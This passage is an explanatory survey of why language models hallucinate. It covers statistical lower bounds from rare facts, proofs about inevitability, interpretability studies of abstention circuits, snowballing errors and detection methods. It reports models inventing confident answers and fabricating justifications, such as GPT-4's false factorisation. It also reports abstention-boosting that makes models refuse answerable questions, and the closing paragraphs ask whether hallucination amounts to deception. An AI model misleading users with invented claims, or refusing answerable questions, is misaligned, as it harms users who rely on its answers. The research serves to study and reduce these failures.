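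Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to statements above the threshold. Scaling those probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would lower the average penalty. They calculate that the penalty changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ, so δ must be zero if training has reached a point where no small adjustment of this kind helps. The calculation uses the average penalty over all text from the source, so it applies to a model that predicts new text well, not to one that has only memorised its training documents.

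A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, because even a model that gave every statement the same probability would achieve it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 provides some evidence that real pretrained models meet stricter standards. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, and less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and Vempala point out, however, that this result comes from a multiple-choice exam, whereas their theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements that a model writes.

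Training a model to predict each token is the same as training it to match the probabilities of whole texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Any other method that matched the probabilities of whole texts equally well would lead to the same errors, so the argument doesn't depend on writing one token at a time.

### Estimating what the training data leaves out

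In the example, the model's error rate almost exactly matched the share of the source missing from its training data. Nobody can count the missing facts directly for real training data, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of things that appear exactly once.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and ten of them are each the only one of their species on the list. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has a 10% chance of belonging to a new species. If we remove any one of the 100 records, its species still appears among the other 99 unless it is one of those ten. A tenth of the recorded birds are therefore new compared with the rest, and it is reasonable to expect about the same chance for the next bird.

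Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. They then prove a bound for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which nature has picked at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. There is only one way to write each answer. "I don't know" also counts as valid, the training data contains no errors, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data does. With a probability of at least 99%:

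err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The 2 comes from each question having two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unlucky sample and shrinks as the training data grows.

Kalai and colleagues explain the key step of the proof in the article's supplement. If the training data doesn't contain the answer to a question, nothing about the trained model can depend on what that answer is, so the proof can treat the answer as if it were picked only after training. The model's probabilities then can't separate the right answer from the wrong ones, and the sorting rule's error rate on these questions averages one half, no better than a coin toss. The factor of 2 in the general theorem turns that half into the whole missing share, which Turing's estimate puts at about sr.

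The table works this out for birthdays, assuming a singleton rate (sr) of 0.2, 364 wrong dates for each person and perfect calibration. The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, in which Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Error rate is at least | A calibrated model can achieve |
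|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | no bound (below zero) | 0.24 or less |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 or less |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.20 or less |

The figure for a million examples is lower only because the proof is less precise at that size, not because a smaller training set leads to fewer mistakes. With a billion examples, the two limits nearly meet, and the error rate of the best calibrated model is between 19% and 20%.

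OpenAI's preprint sums up the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is a good rule of thumb, but the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If the data gives Einstein's birthday 91 times and those of nine other people once each, nine of the ten birthdays appear only once, but the singleton rate is 9%. The error rate likewise assumes that questions come in the same proportions as the training examples, so most would be about Einstein. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

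The errors also need not fall on the facts that appear once. The calibrated model in the proof memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear once, and errs only on questions that the data never answers. The proof uses the facts seen once to estimate how many others are missing. Real models memorise less reliably, so they may well get facts that appear once wrong too, but this theorem doesn't explain those errors.

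National capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors, which are rare in practice. A celebrity's birthday and date of death appear all over the web, while other people's may appear only in a single obituary. Kalai and Vempala expect many unremarkable facts, such as those in the notes of public meetings, to appear only once. They add that companies remove duplicates from their training data, and that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection becomes. If this holds for facts, training on more text will not by itself solve the problem.

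Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't fix this, because Kalai and colleagues' bound holds even when there are many of them. Pretraining teaches a model to abstain on a given question as often as the writers of its training text did, but their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that predicts obituaries well will also state a date, whether or not it knows the right one.

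### How well experiments bear the bound out

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They use the term "monofact" for a fact that appears only once. They started with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

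If the models had been perfectly calibrated, the theorem would have required an error rate near 100% at the top of that range. They weren't, and their miscalibration grew with the share of monofacts, so the results are compatible with the bound. But Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the formula. The exact relationship varied a good deal with the type of model, its size and the data, and they draw conclusions only about the direction of the relationship.

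Some of a bigram model's errors must come from its short memory rather than from missing facts. When it picks the year of a film, it uses the genre but no longer the title, so it can join the beginning of one true record to the end of another. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less.

They then fine-tuned four older neural networks, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts.) Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The share of monofacts ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when that share was low.

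Miao and Kearns also tested whether calibration itself contributes to hallucination. They repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. This made the model overconfident about those examples and so worsened its calibration, while the monofact rate stayed at 27.65%. In the smaller T5 model, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have improved it slightly.

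The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, behaved differently. Repeating examples at the end of training made them hallucinate more, while repeating them at the beginning reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that the method may also make a model keep bringing up the repeated facts. The experiments support the claim that rare facts go with more hallucination and give some support to the claim about calibration. But they used small models and very regular facts, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it, so a test by someone less involved would be useful.

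### Frequent facts that models still got wrong

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which the argument doesn't explain as easily. Kalai and Vempala cite a 2023 incident in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases. Publishers and authors want people to notice their work, so a title usually appears in many places, such as the author's web page, library catalogues and the reference lists of other articles. The singleton rate for these references should therefore be low.

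This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum error rate but no maximum, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala similarly mention limited capacity. A network may have far more adjustable numbers than there are articles, but it also has to use them for everything else it learns. They conclude that letting a model consult a database while it writes can help, even if the database contains only facts from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it, and one could easily apply it in hindsight to any common fact that a model gets wrong.

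The mathematics measures how poor a type of model is by opt, the lowest error rate of any sorting rule that type could produce, with any settings and any threshold. No model of that type can have an err_iiv below opt, so the general theorem gives err ≥ 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ, however much training data there is.

For example, a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model has to treat the two sentences alike because its prediction depends only on "out of". If the sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, but a model that uses more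 of the preceding words could easily get both right.

In a more recent case, Kalai and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. As with SPELL, the difficulty comes from how the word is split into tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, R1 did better because it used that data more effectively.

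The preprint also lists causes that have little to do with rare facts. A model may repeat errors from its training text. When asked an unusual question, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, it may answer a more familiar one instead. Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, would take any computer far too long to answer, so "I don't know" is the best available reply.

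### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala write that their paper, despite its title, should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Others have argued that it is inevitable. The best-known proof, in Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Xu and colleagues prove that for any computable language model, there is some possible world in which it answers infinitely many questions wrongly. The argument starts with a numbered list of all language models of some kind and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then constructs a world, meaning a set of true answers, in which the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong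 about at least one question, and Xu and colleagues extend the method to make every model wrong about infinitely many.

Xu and colleagues assume that each question has exactly one correct output, that the truth may be any function a computer could calculate, and that the model learns about it only from examples of questions and answers. They count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination. Unlike the birthday bound, their argument doesn't involve rare facts or calibration. Instead, they define the truth so that the models get it wrong. They argue that the conclusion carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But proving that a model fails in some possible world doesn't show how often it fails in ours. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets outside help, such as from a search engine or database.

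Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof and strengthen it by constructing a single world in which every language model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. But they reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. For instance, a model could fail on every question longer than a million words and hardly anyone would notice. They prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long the inputs will be. The amount of data needed may be enormous, because they don't assume that language has patterns that would let a model generalise. Still, they make a good case that diagonalisation can't explain the mistakes people meet in practice.

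Other proofs concern a trade-off between validity and breadth, meaning the range of true things a model can write. They build on a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. In their setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and an algorithm has a list of candidate languages but isn't told which is the true one. It sees valid strings one after another and has to produce new ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any such list, some algorithm will eventually stop making mistakes. Their algorithm does this by producing less and less varied output.

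Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this loss is unavoidable for most interesting lists if breadth means being able to produce every valid string not yet seen. Suppose, for example, that the true language is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. However many examples the algorithm has seen, some number hasn't appeared yet, and that number might be forbidden or might still appear later. The algorithm risks leaving out something valid if it avoids that number, and risks an error if it is ready to produce it. No strategy eventually gets this right for every language on the list. The general proof is similar. An algorithm with full breadth and no errors would make it possible to identify the true language, which earlier theorems show often can't be done from examples alone.

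Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the examples are random and all valid. They also assume that the model writes one token at a time, or at least that a computer can check which strings it could produce. If the algorithm also sees invalid strings labelled as such, the obstacle disappears for any list of this kind. They take this as a hopeful sign for post-training, in which models receive feedback on bad answers. The proof also does not rule out an algorithm that avoids hallucination by giving up breadth. Their extreme example is a model that only ever writes "I am a language model".

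Later work has made the trade-off look less severe in some respects. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a newer algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that covers at least half of the true language, measured by density, and makes only a limited number of errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it may not repeat the examples it is given, and those can make up the other half. However, *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that an algorithm produce the most important strings in good time, and proves strong impossibility results for doing so without errors, although the errors can be rare. In November 2026, researchers were still studying how much breadth is compatible with eventual validity (*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, 2026). None of these results gives an error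 rate for an actual chatbot.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to Kalai and Vempala's setting and find that a model usually couldn't avoid hallucination by being badly calibrated. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If a model gives any probability to these missing statements, it will almost certainly give some to false ones. It can spread that probability over many new statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. Under these assumptions, a model can reliably avoid hallucination only by never writing anything new.

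The assumption that all new statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum that appears nowhere in its training data. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on whether statements are true may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new ones.

According to the preprint, claims that hallucination is inevitable hold only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. It describes a system with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums like 3 + 8, and otherwise responds with "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense used in the birthday bound. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates,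 and they limit their claim to models that must eventually answer some question outside their training data. The calculator does this too, but only for sums, which it can work out by a rule without learning the answers from examples.

So the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what to expect of a useful model. People want a chatbot to answer far more questions than this system can, and the proofs give good reasons to doubt that any model can answer that many without ever being wrong. The proofs don't rule out a model that abstains when it lacks a fact. Abstaining is easy for a database, because a search for a missing entry comes back empty, but a neural network has no list of entries to search. It produces a probability for every possible date, whether or not it has ever seen the right one.

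## What happens inside the network when a detail is missing

A language model's internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, and that difference affects whether the model abstains or makes something up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model continued with "Pickleball" and added a correct description of the game. It had no information about Batkin but supplied a sport because the sentence needed one to continue.

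The researchers then asked the same thing as a user would: "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." This time the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. So the same network, missing the same information, can either make up an answer or decline to give one.

### How a network recalls a fact

A model of this kind represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each list separately. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

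*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", using steps that Mor Geva and colleagues identified in 2023. In the early layers, the network adds information about Obama to the list of numbers that represents his name. In the middle layers, attention heads copy that information to the end of the sentence. The upper layers then extract his birthplace, which makes "Honolulu" the likely next word.

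When a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", its early layers add almost no information about Johnston. The words "was born in the city of" still make cities likely, whoever the sentence is about, just as "was born on" makes dates likely, so the model may answer "Portland". This gap-filling explains why the invented detail is nearly always of the right type.

To see how much wrong answers depend on the name, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 unfinished sentences of this sort to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then blocked the attention heads from copying information out of the name and measured how much the probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as an associated hallucination, meaning that something the model had learned about the person led to the wrong answer. One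 example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since the two names often appear together. They classed all other errors as unassociated. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because an answer can depend on a name to any degree.

Llama completed 3,506 of the sentences correctly and made 8,787 errors, about five in six of which (7,381) were unassociated. For these unassociated errors, the network's activity at the end of the sentence was unusually similar from one person to the next, which suggests that the activity mostly reflected the sentence's wording. The network also spread its probabilities over many possible answers.

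The mix of errors changed with the subject's fame, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed subjects, 5% of answers were correct and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Gap-filling is therefore mainly a problem with obscure subjects, and errors like "Chicago" occur mainly with well-known ones.

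### Declining by default

An assistant should abstain when its early layers have no information to add to a name. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes it abstain. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that tend to accompany one recognisable idea, such as Michael Jordan or the state of Texas. To find them, they trained a replacement model that imitates Claude's MLPs with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. They traced how these features affected one another on a single question, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself.

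"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that make an apology more likely. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further, which is why the model declined to say what sport Michael Batkin plays.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate others that the researchers call "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". If this account is right, changing the "known answer" features should turn refusals into answers and answers into refusals. The table lists the main tests.

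| Question | Change inside the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | It sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" features | It does not decline |
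| A paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" features | It invents an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | It eventually declines instead of giving a false answer |

The last two rows concern a mistake that the model made without any interference. When asked to name one paper by Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. Apparently Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not produce the title of a paper he had written. It then named one that suited a deep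 learning researcher.

This is good evidence that familiarity with a name can be mistaken for knowledge of the fact, but weaker evidence that the researchers have found the whole mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline to name Jordan's sport, and it didn't. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the process. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. The study covers only one small model from 2024.

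Earlier work on other models supports the main idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. By changing these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent attributes for things it didn't. They found the patterns in a model that had only been pretrained, but the same patterns affected refusals in the chat version. Models therefore seem to learn to recognise names during pretraining, and post-training seems to link that recognition to whether they refuse to answer. The patterns also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the end of the sentence, so recognition affects recall as well as the decision to answer.

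### When the signal to abstain comes too late

A newer study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), finds a different order of events in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It tested the models on three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable questions in the first set had no definite answer, those in the second came with passages that did not contain the answer, and those in the third took several steps and were missing a necessary document.

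They began with the scores, called logits, that a network gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For each question x, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, such as "Yes", and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure":

Δ(x) = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

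A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues report a margin of 3.25 for one unanswerable question. Because probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, that margin makes the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLPs, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the components that matter. They gave each component a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training with pressure to turn every dial up, and again with pressure to turn every dial down. A component that stayed on despite the downward pressure counts as promoting answers,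 and one that stayed off despite the upward pressure counts as promoting abstention. These two groups, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up 5.2% of the components in the median model.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the networks contained information about which questions they should decline. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The components that promote answers tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Even when a model eventually abstained, the contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, then shifted sharply towards abstaining. When a model gave a false answer, this shift was too small or came too late.

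Making the abstention components up to three times stronger cut the rate of false answers from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised the share of answerable questions on which the models abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. This is a bad tradeoff for most users, because abstentions on answerable questions rose almost as much as false answers fell.

When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the abstention components by 10, 100 and 1,000, false answers levelled off well above zero, with almost no difference between the last two. By contrast, multiplying the answering components by ten nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions. The researchers conclude that the abstention components can correct a tendency to answer but cannot guarantee abstention by themselves. However, amplifying components this much overwhelms nearly everything else in the network, so the result is weak evidence of how they behave in normal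 use.

The label "answer-promoting" is also too simple, because removing those components made models answer more often. Changes from abstaining to answering were more common than the reverse (31.7% versus 3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the network tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, an ability it largely loses without them.

The study of ten open models cites the Anthropic study but does not test the circuit described there. Both studies suggest that models sometimes answer despite containing a signal that should have stopped them, and that changing a small part of the network can change whether they answer. The studies differ on whether models start out inclined to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless recognition suppresses the refusal, while in the ten open models, the early layers favour an answer and the pressure to abstain comes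 later.

Both accounts may be correct for the models they describe, since companies train their assistants differently and the questions also differ. A passage about a famous battle can be full of familiar names without containing the answer, and on the Anthropic account, recognizing those names would wrongly suppress a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, so their results don't directly explain the Karpathy mistake, which was a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Applying their method to questions about Batkin and Karpathy would be a good way to compare the two accounts.

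### After the first invented detail

Once the model has written "Pickleball", it naturally describes pickleball next. That description happened to be true, but when later sentences have to fit an earlier mistake, they can be false too.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token, before any working. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17%.

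After a wrong answer, the models always gave a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, although the product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9,677. When the researchers checked the false justifications this way, ChatGPT recognised 67% as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could reject most of these claims when no earlier answer depended on them, so missing knowledge was not the main problem. The porcelain answer may have arisen in a similar way, except that the user supplied the first false claim.

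The test used only prime numbers, which is a weakness. A model that tended to answer "No" would have called the numbers composite, then denied each factor when asked about it and received credit for spotting its mistake. The senator questions are more convincing. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately where he had studied, it named Bowdoin College.

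Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions removed all the errors about senators and left error rates of at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Current reasoning models should therefore make far fewer errors on these particular questions. But errors can also snowball within the step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly after reasoning this way, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

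More recent tests have given conflicting results on how far an early mistake spreads. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for short biographies of 183 people. They made the first sentence of each false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. In the next sentence, 91.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. Over the rest of the biography, accuracy was slightly higher after the false opening.

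This is a mild test, because hardly anything else in a biography depends on whether an actor was born in 1942 or 1943, while a false claim that 9,677 is not prime needs a false factor to support it. An invented profession would have been a harder test than a date, since it could affect every later sentence about the person's career.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found a stronger effect. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. To check whether hard problems were just causing errors throughout, they also edited the earlier items and had the models continue.

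One experiment used a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the original sequence, so one mistake gives no logical reason for another. But corrupting earlier letters made later ones less accurate, and correcting earlier mistakes made later letters more accurate, though by a smaller amount. Errors can therefore spread even when later output doesn't need to be consistent with them, but this task involves applying a rule rather than remembering facts.

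The best recent evidence on factual writing is *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which checked individual claims in long answers from open models against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 1.71. The pattern held within answers that mixed true and false claims, so it is not only a result of comparing easy topics with hard ones.

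The larger model was more accurate after both supported and unsupported claims, although an error raised its risk of another by a larger factor. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the figures above gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. Chakrabarti's summary, "Bigger language models are less reliable", is therefore misleading if one cares about the total number of errors.

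Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. Where a model's probabilities diverged sharply from those of a stronger model, the procedure made it less likely to pick the tokens on which their disagreement was unusual. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, which is evidence that the choice of words at those points causes some of the later errors. The method needs a better model running alongside, so an ordinary user could not apply it, and Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what a practical method might achieve.

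### Repeating and inventing

Zhao and colleagues offer another reason why long answers contain more errors. In their experiment, 94.5% of the claims in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in 500-word ones. They argue that GPT-4o used its most reliable facts first and then had to fill the remaining space with doubtful ones. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it could move on to others.

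When a model runs out of facts, what it does next depends partly on how capable it is. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models openings such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five colours. They tested models including eight sizes of Pythia, a family trained on the same data in the same way. Small models tended to repeat items they had already listed. Larger ones got more items right, but they also invented more and repeated less.

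The same shift appeared with made-up subjects, where any specific answer is wrong. For example, the researchers invented the name Haru Tanemura and asked models to list 25 manga by that author. A model should decline, but none of the Pythia models did. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones.

A single model changed in the same direction as it trained. After a few billion tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. With more training, it produced more correct facts and more invented ones. Instruction tuning generally had a similar effect. The largest Llama 3 model was an exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, but about the same share of the facts it did give was false.

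Within one long answer, the order tended to reverse. Models began with correct items, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced the repetition but increased the inventions. This made the errors harder for readers to spot, because they can see "blue" listed six times but have to look up a plausible manga title.

The models in this study are old, and its prompts demanded 25 items even when only five existed, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often a current assistant invents things. But the study does show why hallucination could become more noticeable as models improved. A weak model may lack both the facts and the skill to write a convincing substitute, while a stronger one has learned what manga titles look like and can invent plausible ones when it doesn't know the real ones.

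### Does the model know that it is guessing?

If a network's activity differs between recalling a fact and filling a gap, a detector might use that difference to warn the user. Cheang and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes to tell correct answers from errors using the network's internal activity. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

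The probes scored 0.91–0.93 on Llama's unassociated errors, such as a wrong birthplace for an unfamiliar name, but only 0.58–0.69 on associated errors, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 on the first group and 0.49, no better than chance, on the second. The network produced "Chicago" through the same steps as a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the probes detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true.

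Their attempt to teach Llama to abstain had the same limit. They fine-tuned it to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers on others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that would have led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that would have led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it did badly on both kinds.

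Nguyen and colleagues had more success with unanswerable questions. The activity of their circuit contained information about when to abstain that the model used poorly. They trained a small classifier on this activity and used it to decide when the model should abstain. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin, and unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%.

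The classifier also worked on two sets of questions that were not in its training data. It was right on 86–95% of one, where the models' own margin already did well, and on 73–80% of the other. Its gain over the margin averaged 6.9 points, roughly half the gain on questions like those in its training data. Both new sets again tested whether a question could be answered, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would catch a wrong date in an ordinary biography.

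Someone without access to a network's internal activity can ask the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which was a good sign that it was guessing. Semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, puts a number on such disagreement. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one, and calculates

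SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. (Some versions weight the answers by their probability.) Three identical answers give 0, and three different ones, as with Kalai's birthday, give ln 3, or about 1.10. Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler consistency check that needs only two answers.

Semantic entropy can flag a false answer when the model's guesses vary, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time. Cheang and colleagues report that checks of this type struggle with associated errors. On Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions, semantic entropy's average AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

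Semantic entropy is also worse at detecting invented claims in the middle of a long answer. In Chakrabarti's experiment, it was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims. This is probably because the first invention narrows what can plausibly follow. A model that has said someone is a violinist may then consistently say that they studied at a conservatory, and the agreement between attempts looks like knowledge.

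Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been trained or instructed to reason before answering. Reasoning made the answers more accurate, but it made the models' confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than the confidence a model stated in words.

A stronger claim is that the model is aware of misleading the user. According to Astral Codex Ten, features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates, but the essay doesn't describe the experiment, so the claim is hard to assess. If true, it would fit the finding that networks carry information about unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions.

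But *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as requiring that the model itself consider the belief false, and a guess like "Pickleball" doesn't necessarily meet that condition. The confident tone could be called deceptive because it implies knowledge the model lacks, but showing this would require evidence that the model represents its own ignorance and that the tone serves to hide it.

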